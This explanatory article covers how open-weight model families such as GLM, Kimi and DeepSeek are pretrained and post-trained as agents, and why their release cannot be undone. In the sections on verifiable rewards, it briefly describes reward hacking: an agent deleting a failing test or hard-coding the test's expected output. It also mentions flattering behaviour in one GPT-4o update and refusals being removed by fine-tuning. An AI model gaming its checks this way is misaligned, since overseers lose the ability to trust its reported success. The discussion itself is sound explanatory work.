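# Open-weight language model families: how they are trained and how their behaviour as agents is evaluated

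## What an open-weight model family is, and why its release cannot be undone

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Z.ai, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China publish such models, as do OpenAI in the United States and Mistral in France. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, hosts many of the files. Developers increasingly train these models to work as agents, which carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a command line or a web browser. Once a developer publishes the files, nobody can take them back, which matters both for how developers train the models and for how people find out what the models will do.

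### Weights, training and agents

A language model consists of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a comparatively short program that applies them. The program reads text as tokens, each about a word long or shorter, and uses the weights to compute which token is likely to come next. It adds one token to the text and repeats the process. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) places the weights at the centre of the debate on openness because they hold what the model learned in training. The program is easy to obtain. Z.ai's Hugging Face page for *GLM-5.3* gives two commands for running the model, one to install a general-purpose server program and one to start it with the model's weights.

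Developers produce the weights in two stages. In pretraining, which takes most of the computing power, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions, refuse requests or operate tools. It learns to do so in post-training, which covers all later training. This is chiefly fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores the model's outputs and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Capability gains increasingly come from post-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research by over 100 experts. Post-training also produces the model's habit of refusing dangerous requests, so that habit is stored in the same weights that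 users download.

The large models of 2026 often use a mixture-of-experts design, in which the network contains many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 896 experts and uses 16 at a time, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Of its 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion (3.7 per cent) are active, meaning that they take part in computing any one token. The number of active parameters largely determines how much computation each token requires. The machine must still keep all the experts in memory, because the router may pick any of them for the next token.

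Kimi K3's weights are a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). That is about four and a half bits per parameter, so Moonshot has already quantised the model, meaning it has stored the weights at low numerical precision to save space. Even so, no ordinary computer can hold it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that misuse of the largest open-weight models is mostly a concern with well-resourced actors. Concordia AI, a social enterprise for AI safety, produced the framework with Z.ai, which publishes such models itself. Their conclusion is fair for a model of this size, though renting cloud machines makes it easier to run, and smaller models need few resources to run.

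A model only outputs text, so an agent also needs software around it, called a harness. Suppose a shop's booking code rejects 29 February 2028 and the owner wants the bug fixed. The harness sends the model the owner's request, standing instructions and a list of tools for reading files, editing files and running tests. The model outputs a request to run the tests. The harness runs them and adds the result, one failure out of forty, to the model's next input. The model then outputs a request for the file with the date check, where February has 28 days in every year. After receiving the file, it outputs a corrected line, which the harness writes to disk, and a request to run the tests again. All forty pass. The model outputs a short report instead of another tool request, and the loop ends.

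The full record of these steps is the trajectory. If the model had deleted the failing test, the run would also have finished without a failure, and an evaluator would need the trajectory to tell the two runs apart. The result also depends on the harness, since the same weights would have left the bug in place with a limit of two steps. Any evaluation of an agent therefore measures the weights and harness together.

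### Degrees of openness

Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels of release, from models that no outsider can use to models that come with everything needed to rebuild them. Much of the practical difference is between API access, open weights and full openness.

An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's program send requests to the developer's servers. The customer can build products on the model and test it from outside, and some developers also let customers fine-tune it, but the weights stay on the developer's servers.

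With open weights, an outsider can run the model without the developer's knowledge, train it further on any data, inspect and alter the values it computes internally, compress it and pass on copies. Most such releases leave out the training data and code. Companies and newspapers often call them "open source", which overstates what outsiders get. A fully open model also comes with the data, code and documentation, so other groups can try to repeat the training or check whether benchmark questions were in the training data.

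Licence terms vary independently of this scale. The MIT licence, which Z.ai used for earlier GLM models, permits almost any use, but the company wrote its own licence for GLM-5.3. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重* that the new licence allows local use, fine-tuning and commercial use, but requires firms with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a security review before they offer the model to others as a service. Moonshot has also added restrictions. Its July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 only required very large commercial users to display the model's name. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro also requires companies that sell access to the model and take in over $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement.

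Licence terms like these deter companies that have something to lose in court. Özcan and colleagues doubt that they have much effect on anyone else, and point to allegations of Chinese military use of Meta's open-weight models, a use that Meta's licence expressly prohibited.

Publishing weights has considerable benefits. Organisations can keep sensitive data on their own premises. The payments company Revolut, for example, had 2,000 engineers programming with GLM-5.3 on its own servers (Xataka, *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*). Small groups can adapt a model to a minority language or to legal drafting without the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading model costs to develop. Researchers can study the internals, which an API does not expose, and check a developer's claims. Open weights also help defenders. In July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 against an attacker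 after a commercial frontier model had refused to help (SiliconANGLE, *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker*, 2026). Tse and colleagues see a political benefit in spreading the ability to build and govern AI beyond a few rich firms and countries. Bengio and colleagues accept that these benefits may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous.

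### One family and its members

A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a base model, an architecture or a training method. One example is Z.ai's GLM-5 line. Z.ai tested the first model, GLM-5, anonymously under the name Pony Alpha before releasing it. GLM-5.3 followed in August 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) describes it as an evolution of GLM-5.2 with extensive post-training, and gives its size as 753 billion parameters. On 23 November 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.4, which also builds on GLM-5. Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表* (2026) explains that the model passes its input through 28 of its layers twice, which adds depth without adding parameters. Z.ai appears to have done the expensive pretraining once and built several models from it.

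Models with the same family name may have less in common than readers expect. GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller and cheaper variant, has 320 billion parameters, of which 18 billion are active. News Anyway's *Z.ai Ox Alpha Model's Secret Run Breaks OpenRouter Records* (2026) reports that it was trained on 30 trillion tokens, including images and video as well as text, and that its design for attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another, differs from GLM-5.3's. These details suggest that it was pretrained separately and is probably not a trimmed version of GLM-5.3. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a safety result for one holds for the other.

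Kimi K3.1 Pro is an upgraded Kimi K3 that Moonshot post-trained with far more computing power, according to The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The two models have the same parameter counts, so if they behave differently, post-training is the likely cause.

These were the newest downloadable models of three large Chinese families in early December 2026:

| Family and developer | Latest open release | Parameters | Licence |
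|---|---|---|---|
| GLM (Z.ai) | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 753 billion in total | Z.ai's own; security review for very large hosts |
| GLM (Z.ai), smaller variant | GLM-5.3-Flash, August 2026 | 320 billion in total, 18 billion active | MIT |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 2.8 trillion in total, 104 billion active | Moonshot's own; conditions for large firms |
| DeepSeek (DeepSeek) | V4.1-Flash, September 2026; revision 1017, October 2026 | 552 billion in total; 8 billion active for input, 16 billion for output | MIT (September release) |

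GLM-5.4 has no row because Z.ai had not published its weights. The company has promised to release them after it finishes its safety work, but has set no date. The DeepSeek figures come from DeepSeek (2026), and the licence comes from Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts*. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model* quotes the company describing the October revision as a minor update.

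Other families in use include Alibaba's Qwen, Xiaomi's MiMo, Nvidia's Nemotron, Mistral's models and Inkling. MiMo's V2.6-Pro competes with DeepSeek's model on cost. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, in sizes of roughly 120 and 20 billion parameters. It was the company's first open-weight release since 2019.

### The controls that a developer gives up

A developer that hosts its own model can monitor requests for signs of abuse and use separate models, called classifiers, to block dangerous inputs and outputs. It can also check who its customers are, ban accounts, watermark outputs, patch a fault for every user at once, and withdraw the model.

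DeepSeek used the last of these powers on 14 September 2026, when it began sending every request for V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash, a newer model it judged better. Customers received answers from a different model without having changed anything in their own software. But DeepSeek had published the weights of the V4 preview at its launch, and the switch did not affect the copies on other people's machines.

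Such copies lack most of the controls. Monitoring and bans cover only traffic that passes through the developer's servers, and anyone who runs the model locally can leave out the watermark. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) observes that users can trivially disable classifiers shipped with the weights. A company that hosts someone else's open-weight model can choose to add its own filters and account checks.

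After release, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and a fault in a popular base model persists in the products that other firms have built on it. The developer can withdraw the model only by taking down the download page. Bengio and colleagues consider that a real obstacle for casual users but a weak one for anyone determined, who can look for a copy elsewhere. Every copy includes the safeguards inside the weights, such as refusals, but further training can remove them.

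Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b had over three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If a similar fault had been found in that model, OpenAI could only have published a better version and advised people to switch.

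Release is thus one-directional, as Tse and colleagues put it, because a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any later date but can never withdraw them. This is a reason to delay, since a company that holds its weights back for a few weeks loses only that time, while one that publishes too early cannot correct the error. It may explain why Z.ai spent two additional weeks on safety evaluation before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3.

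Releasing the weights also means that an evaluator has to consider both the model as shipped and all the ways others can modify and run it. A hosted model reaches its users in a configuration the developer chooses, with filters on and traffic monitored, so a test of that configuration is informative about actual use. People will run an open-weight model without filters, at lower precision, and in harnesses that did not exist at release. They will also fine-tune it for their own purposes, which can weaken its refusals unintentionally, and a few will fine-tune it to do harm.

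Evaluators cannot work through all of that, but they can estimate how much an outsider with a given budget and skill level could get out of the weights. Casper and colleagues similarly argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make the work onerous. Evaluators have to make their estimate before publication, while a bad result can still stop the release.

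## Pretraining: what developers disclose about data, architecture and compute

Developers describe pretraining in technical reports, which they usually publish alongside the weights. Recent reports cover the network's design at length but the training data much more briefly, and they seldom include the amount of compute used.

*GLM-5* (2026), by Zhipu AI (Z.ai's Chinese name) and Tsinghua University, covers the base model that Z.ai appears to have reused for GLM-5.3. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers V4-Pro and V4-Flash. V4.1-Flash has different parameter counts, so the paper's figures may not apply to it. *K2-Horizon* (2026) is a useful comparison and presents six fully open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. These models are unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2.

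### Collecting and filtering text

Most of the text comes from the web, where most pages are of little use for training, so Z.ai ranks them with classifiers, small models that score each page. One identifies text that resembles known high-quality writing. Another, trained partly on Wikipedia entries, identifies pages that contain uncommon facts but would otherwise score too low to keep. The code comes from hosting platforms and web pages, and contains 28 per cent more unique text than the previous model's code data. For mathematics and science, Z.ai collects web pages, books and papers, scores them with a language model, and keeps the most educational.

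Stricter filtering does not always help. Poolside's *Laguna XS.2 and M.1*, a company post about two coding models, reports that the top-scoring pages leaned towards science and reasoning. Poolside therefore kept some mid- and low-scoring pages for variety, which gave it about twice as many unique tokens without lowering performance. It also found that removing duplicates across the whole collection, instead of within each snapshot of the web, discards a disproportionate amount of good text.

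The developer must then decide how much of each kind of text to use. Poolside trains about 60 trial models on different mixtures, fits a regression that predicts test scores from the proportions, and looks for a better mixture. In these trials, general web text tended to lower coding scores. The K2-Horizon team chose its mixture by predicting scores at full scale, and arrived at one dominated by web text. The two results need not conflict, since Poolside prioritizes code.

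Developers differ more visibly over synthetic text, which is text generated by a model. Z.ai filters it out of its mathematics and science data, though it adds synthetic material at a later stage. DeepSeek removes mass-produced and templated pages from its web data to reduce the risk of model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output lose quality and variety. But synthetic text makes up about 13 per cent of the mixture for Poolside's Laguna XS.2, and K2-Horizon's pretraining data includes about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. DeepSeek is concerned about machine-written pages of unknown origin, whereas Poolside and the K2-Horizon team generate text for a purpose and can check it.

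### Choosing an architecture

The largest model in each of these families is a mixture of experts. Each layer of V4-Pro, for example, has one expert that processes every token and 384 others, from which the router picks six per token.

Much recent design work concerns attention. In the standard design, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so the computation grows with the square of the input's length. This is a serious problem for agents, because their input gets longer with every tool result.

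GLM-5 uses an attention method introduced by DeepSeek, in which a small component called an indexer scores the earlier tokens and the model attends only to the 2,048 with the highest scores. This cuts the computation for attention on long inputs by a factor of 1.5 to 2. Z.ai first trained the model without the indexer, then adapted it with only 20 billion more tokens. Z.ai also tried a simpler method on a 9-billion-parameter model, making every second layer attend only to nearby tokens. Even after further training, the model's score on RULER, a long-input test, was 45 at 128,000 tokens, down from 75.

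DeepSeek-V4 alternates between two kinds of layer. One merges the stored entries for every four tokens into one and, in V4-Pro, selects up to 1,024 of the merged entries to attend to. The other merges the entries for every 128 tokens and attends to all the results, which number about 7,800 for an input of a million tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that at that length V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the computation per token that DeepSeek-V3.2 needed, and 10 per cent of the memory for stored entries. Nvidia's models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) instead combine Transformer layers with Mamba layers, which keep a running summary of fixed size rather than storing every earlier token.

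### The main run and the later stages

During the main run, the training program adjusts the weights after each batch of text. V4-Pro's batches reached 94.4 million tokens. At that size, training on 33 trillion tokens would take about 350,000 adjustments.

During pretraining, DeepSeek's prediction errors repeatedly jumped, and returning to an earlier copy of the weights helped only for a while. The company traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse. It found two remedies: choosing experts with a slightly older copy of the weights, and capping the extreme values. DeepSeek says it does not fully understand why they work.

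Training starts on short passages because they take less compute to process. DeepSeek began at 4,000 tokens and lengthened the passages in steps to a million. Z.ai first trained GLM-5 on 27 trillion tokens, then on 1 trillion in passages of up to 32,000 tokens, 500 billion at 128,000 and 50 billion at 200,000. Developers call these later stages mid-training and also use them to change the data. Z.ai added about 10 million pairs, each containing a GitHub issue (a report of a fault or a request for a change) and a pull request (a proposed change to the code). It joined each pair with the relevant source files so that the model could learn how issues lead to code changes.

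The Chinese company Meituan notes in its *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) that ordinary text contains almost no records of an agent calling tools over many steps, so it makes its own. It rewrites tutorials as sequences of tool calls. It also builds small simulated environments, runs chains of calls in them, and checks that the final state is correct. Z.ai, DeepSeek and the K2-Horizon team also add agent data during mid-training. Base models of this generation have therefore learned something about tool use before post-training begins, so an evaluator who compares a base model with the finished one can't credit post-training with all of the finished model's skill as an agent.

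### Estimating the compute

When a developer does not state how much computation a training run took, outsiders can estimate it:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the approximation C ≈ 6ND, C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. Processing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token.

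Poolside's Laguna XS.2 has 3 billion active parameters and was trained on 30 trillion tokens, so its estimated training compute is 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²), or 5.4 × 10²³ operations. GLM-5 has 40 billion active parameters and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, which gives 6.8 × 10²⁴. A model with the same number of active parameters as GLM-5 would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

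Two other models are closer to the 10²⁵ threshold. According to *Inkling* (Willison, 2026), the Inkling model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab has 41 billion active parameters and was trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. The formula puts its training compute at about 1.1 × 10²⁵. V4-Pro comes to 9.7 × 10²⁴, which is 3 per cent below the threshold, but the formula is not accurate enough to show which side it is on.

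A model's total parameter count is a poor guide to its training compute. K2-Horizon's flagship has 375 billion parameters, but only about 24 billion are active, and its main run of 15.1 trillion tokens took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations by this formula. Another K2-Horizon model, with 32 billion parameters, all active, trained on 22 trillion tokens and used about twice as much compute. Compute is also a loose guide to ability. A third K2-Horizon model has a seventh as many active parameters as the 32-billion-parameter model and trained on the same data, but its scores match or come within a few points of that model's on every benchmark.

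Chip-hours provide a check on the estimate. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ per chip per second. That is a third of the chip's rated 16-bit speed, which is plausible for a large run. Outsiders can't repeat the check for V4 because DeepSeek's account of its pretraining gives no chip-hours. The V4 report also lacks the "Compute Clusters" section that appeared in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

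The formula's most important omission is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts at each task and other models may score them. In the reasoning stage, for example, Z.ai had GLM-5 produce 32 attempts per problem. D includes none of this text. The K2-Horizon team reports 4.7 days of reinforcement learning for its flagship, followed by 8.6 days of fine-tuning, but running time can't be converted into operations without knowing how many chips were in use. The estimates for GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 therefore cover only pretraining, and the true totals are higher by an unknown amount.

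Meta trained the base model described in *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) to match the predictions of a second model, Muse Spark, whose training the formula does not count. The formula also omits the computation for generating synthetic text, for Poolside's trial models, and for the comparisons between tokens in attention, which become significant on long inputs. It assumes that each active parameter is used once per token, which is untrue of GLM-5.4 because it repeats layers.

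### How much developers disclose

The table compares what four developers provide in their accounts of pretraining. The compute figures are estimates from the formula.

| | GLM-5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Laguna M.1 | K2-Horizon 375B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 40 billion | 49 billion | 23 billion | 24 billion |
| Tokens | 28.5 trillion | 33 trillion | 30 trillion | 17 trillion, including mid-training |
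| Data sources | Broad types, a few named | Broad types only | Broad types only | Pretraining datasets published |
| Filtering | Methods described | Brief description | Methods described | Code published |
| Hardware | Not stated | Not stated | 6,144 Nvidia Hopper chips; no running time | Training logs published |
| Estimated compute | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Data cut-off | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Outsiders can inspect the data |

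Z.ai lists seven makes of Chinese chip that it adapted GLM-5 to run on, including Huawei's Ascend, but the list doesn't show which chips were used to train the model. Thinking Machines Lab is even vaguer about Inkling's data. Willison found almost nothing of interest in its documentation, which mentions material from the open internet, public repositories and unnamed third parties.

The K2-Horizon release includes 21.6 terabytes of pretraining data, 380 intermediate copies of the models, and the training code. For mid-training and post-training, the team supplies programs that regenerate the data, though running them may produce similar text rather than the exact text used in training. The Allen Institute for AI had released comparable material for smaller models with *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), including full training data and thousands of intermediate copies. Such releases are still unusual.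 Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none provided the information about data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

The broadest independent measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed thirteen companies and found an average score of 41, down from 58 a year earlier. It used stricter versions of several indicators, so the fall overstates how much companies' behaviour changed. Training data and compute were among the topics companies disclosed least about.

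IBM, which publishes open weights, scored 95 for disclosure in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the highest score in the index's history, while DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26. Open-weight developers scored higher than closed ones on average only because of IBM and AI21 Labs, whose mean was 81. Going by the published figures, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, the best-known open-weight developers, averaged 30, slightly below the average of about 35 for the eight closed developers.

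The index assessed DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3, which predate the current families, and did not cover Z.ai or Moonshot. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still treated this edition as current in October 2026. DeepSeek and Alibaba submitted no reports, so the researchers compiled the information themselves; companies that take part tend to score higher.

Competition and the fear of lawsuits give companies reasons to keep their training data secret, but the EU's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of it. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) reviewed the five summaries they could find. Four passed, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss model Apertus, while Microsoft's summary for Phi failed. OpenAI, Google and xAI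 had published none. Since small teams managed to comply, large companies can't easily justify their failure to do so by the effort required.

### What an evaluator cannot find out

If a model's training data included the test questions, a high score may reflect memorization. Unless the data is public, evaluators rely on what the developer discloses, and Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its tests.

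GLM-5's mid-training data could overlap with SWE-bench Verified, a common test in which coding agents must fix real GitHub issues. Z.ai trained the model on about 10 million pairs of GitHub issues and pull requests, after loosening its rules on which repositories to include. In describing this data, Z.ai does not name the repositories or say whether it excluded those in the test, so outsiders cannot tell whether GLM-5 was trained on the test's answers.

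Evaluators sometimes avoid the problem by writing questions about events after the training data ends. This requires a cut-off date that also covers mid-training and post-training, when developers may add newer text. If the developer gives no date, the safest choice is material published after the weights were released.

Even when the training data is published, evaluators cannot always tell whether it contains a test question. Synthetic text generation may have turned the question into a dialogue or a list, which a search for the original wording would miss. Searching trillions of tokens for similar meaning is slower and less certain. The K2-Horizon report and *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute, both include sections on removing test material from the training data, and outsiders can at least check the result against the data.

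Undisclosed training data also makes it hard to tell what dangerous material a model was trained on. DeepSeek prioritised scientific papers and technical reports, and Z.ai collected books and papers. Their descriptions of filtering cover quality, duplicates and machine-written text, but do not mention removing hazardous biology or chemistry. If such a model gives no useful answer to a question about growing a dangerous virus, it may never have learned the answer, or it may have learned the answer and then learned to refuse. The two cases can look alike from the outside. If the model merely refuses, a modest amount of further training could expose the knowledge, whereas someone misusing a model that was never trained on the material would have to supply it. For this reason, some developers filter hazardous data as a safeguard. When the developer does not disclose the data, an evaluator has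 to fine-tune the model to find out which case applies.

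## Training a model to act as an agent

Mid-training gives a base model some practice with tool calls, but the model learns to finish long tasks mainly in post-training. Developers first build tasks and environments in which a model can attempt them. They collect trajectories from these environments and fine-tune the model on the good ones. Then they run reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's own attempts.

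Few developers document these steps well. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* that DeepSeek's report on V4 has more than 50 pages but describes the training data in two paragraphs. In their own project, OpenThoughts-Agent, they publish their data and compare many ways of choosing it. Meituan has also described its training of LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601, a model with 560 billion parameters. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that Prime Intellect built from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a base model published by Z.ai, doing all the post-training itself.

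### Where the tasks come from

Programming tasks are the easiest to find, because public code repositories are full of them. In INTELLECT-3's software engineering environments, each task is an issue from a GitHub project. The agent works in a container with a copy of the project, where it can run shell commands and edit files for up to 200 turns. After the agent submits its changes, the environment runs the project's tests and checks whether the relevant ones, which failed before, now pass. Prime Intellect keeps over 20,000 container images for such tasks.

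Tasks for other kinds of tool use are scarce, so Meituan generates the tools as well as the tasks. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* presents a pipeline that turns a description of a domain into a set of tools, with their databases and code. Unit tests and a debugging agent catch errors, and over 95 per cent of the designs become working tools. The collection covers more than 20 domains, with over 60 tools in each. Many tools depend on others. For instance, a tool that cancels a booking might need a booking number that only a search tool returns.

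To make a task, the pipeline picks a chain of connected tools, fills the databases with the records the chain needs, and writes a request that the chain can satisfy. It then adds more tools, so the agent has to find the right ones among at least 20. Adding them at random could leave the databases inconsistent. An agent might then do everything correctly and still fail, and training would steer it away from a correct solution. Meituan therefore adds a tool only when the existing tools and records supply everything it depends on.

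Each of these tasks includes a user profile, since real users often leave out details that an agent has to ask for. A second model can play the user, but not always reliably. When Meituan tested its model on τ²-Bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer service requests, the standard simulated user sometimes behaved so abnormally that Meituan replaced it with GPT-4.1.

To create search tasks, Meituan starts from obscure Wikipedia entries and follows links to related ones until it has a small network of facts. A language model turns part of the network into a question and makes the names, dates and numbers vague, so that no single search finds the answer. A separate agent then looks for other answers, and Meituan drops the question if one of them is also correct.

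Z.ai used agents to build environments for GLM-5.3. SiliconANGLE reports that these agents modelled the environments on real software projects and wrote exercises for each one, including some exercises that took days to complete. A separate judge agent confirmed that the exercises could be solved.

### Checking success automatically

Developers call the scores from such environments verifiable rewards because a program can compute them with a definite check. For code, the program runs tests. For a task that uses databases, it can check whether they end up in the right state. INTELLECT-3's search environment compares the agent's answer with a known one and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not.

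These checks sometimes reject good work. Prime Intellect found that its rule-based checker for mathematics marked a significant share of correct answers as wrong, so it now uses a model with 7 billion parameters to recheck every rejected answer. If a sandbox crashes while the agent is working, the company excludes the attempt from training, since the crash is not evidence of whether the agent chose well.

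Accepting bad work is probably worse than rejecting good work. If a checker requires particular tests to pass, it would catch an agent that deleted a failing test in a shop's booking code, but the agent could still write code that recognises the test's input and returns the expected answer. Reinforcement learning would then make this trick more common, a problem known as reward hacking. Checking only the result also misses side effects, such as the unrequested activity found during the training of ROME, another agent model.

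### Choosing trajectories to imitate

A model that almost never succeeds learns little from its own attempts, so developers usually fine-tune it first on successful trajectories, often from another model. At this stage, Meituan cares less about raising benchmark scores than about getting the model to format its tool calls reliably and try varied approaches, because reinforcement learning needs both.

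Meituan requires more than success from a trajectory before training on it. A coding trajectory must be reproducible and fix the issue without breaking anything else, and Meituan removes mistaken or redundant actions. In tool-use trajectories, it keeps failed calls as context but does not train the model to produce them. In a search trajectory, the agent must check every condition in the question, because otherwise the model might learn to guess from partial evidence.

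INTELLECT-3 went through two rounds of fine-tuning. The first used about 217 billion tokens of general conversation and reasoning. The second added 3.3 billion tokens of agentic data, about 1.5% of the total, covering software engineering, tool use and attempts at tasks in the company's own environments. It also extended the maximum sequence length from 65,000 to 98,000 tokens.

Raoof and colleagues tested which data choices matter most. For each variant, they generated 10,000 trajectories, fine-tuned the same 8-billion-parameter model on them, and ran it three times on each task in three benchmarks of coding and command-line work. They compared 95 task sources this way. On a 100-task sample of SWE-bench Verified, scores differed by up to 30 percentage points depending on the source. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, they ranged from 0.4 to 10.9 per cent.

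The best sources of training data helped on different benchmarks. Synthetic bug-fixing tasks improved SWE-bench scores the most, while questions from the computing forum Super User improved Terminal-Bench scores. Mixing equal shares of the top four or top eight sources gave better all-round results than using the top source alone.

Raoof and colleagues had language models combine tasks, add constraints or make them harder, but none of these changes worked better than leaving the tasks alone. Selecting tasks on which GPT-5 used more tokens helped by about 3 points. Among filters on the trajectories, dropping those with fewer than five turns helped most. The remaining trajectories were longer, so the team repeated the comparison with equal numbers of tokens, and the gain remained. The choice of model to imitate also mattered, and imitating the one with the best benchmark scores did not give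 the best results.

The final dataset has 100,000 examples. After fine-tuning on it, Qwen3-32B averaged 44.8 per cent across seven benchmarks, compared with 40.9 per cent for Nemotron-Terminal-32B, the strongest earlier model with open agentic data. On the two best-known tests, it led by 12.1 points on SWE-bench Verified (54.0 against 41.9 per cent) and by 1.1 points, or about one task out of 89, on Terminal-Bench 2.0. It also did better on several benchmarks that the team had set aside until it finished choosing the data, so the recipe is less likely to suit only the tests used to develop it.

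I would put more trust in the large differences between sources than in the exact order of the best ones.

With 95 candidates and small benchmarks, some sources will have ranked highly by luck. The ranking might also differ for a much larger model or for reinforcement learning.

### Learning from groups of attempts

A widely used method of reinforcement learning is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model attempts the same task several times, and the training program compares each attempt with the rest of the group by calculating its advantage:

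A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. The program adjusts the weights to make the tokens in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The further the advantage is from zero, the stronger the adjustment.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at fixing the booking code, and two succeed. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The advantage is (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, for each success and (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58, for each failure. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so a rare success has a stronger effect.

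If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from the group, even though the developer has used compute to run eight attempts.

INTELLECT-3's version subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. In the same example, the advantages would be +0.75 and −0.25, and a lone success would get +0.875. Rare successes still count for more, but by a smaller margin than with the division.

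The formula makes task difficulty very important. If a model solves a task 1 per cent of the time, a group of eight attempts has only about an 8 per cent chance of including a success. Sixteen attempts raise that to about 15 per cent. If the model solves the task half the time, more than 99 per cent of groups of eight contain both successes and failures. The model learns nothing by this method from a task it never solves.

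The tasks suitable for training also change as the model improves. Prime Intellect estimates difficulty in advance by having a small model attempt most problems 8 or 16 times. During training, it discards groups of attempts at the same problem if they all have the same outcome, and it stops using problems that the model being trained always solves. Meituan starts with easier tasks and moves on to harder ones, and it gives more attempts to tasks with low success rates.

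### Long trajectories, slow environments and faulty tools

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, which is a crude way to assign credit when an agent has taken 200 turns. A successful attempt may include dozens of useless steps, all of which become more likely, and one late mistake can make the many good decisions before it less likely.

One alternative is to train a second model, called a value model, to estimate the eventual reward from any point in a trajectory. An action gets credit if it raises the estimate. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SAO, a method that uses a value model and that Z.ai used to train GLM-5.2. Tool results complicate the estimates because the agent does not write or control them. SAO therefore skips over each tool result and compares the estimate at the end of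 one action with the estimate at the start of the next.

SAO also needs only one attempt per task. GRPO cannot train on a group of attempts until the slowest one finishes. By then the weights have changed, and the attempts that finished earlier are out of date. SAO uses each attempt as soon as it is complete.

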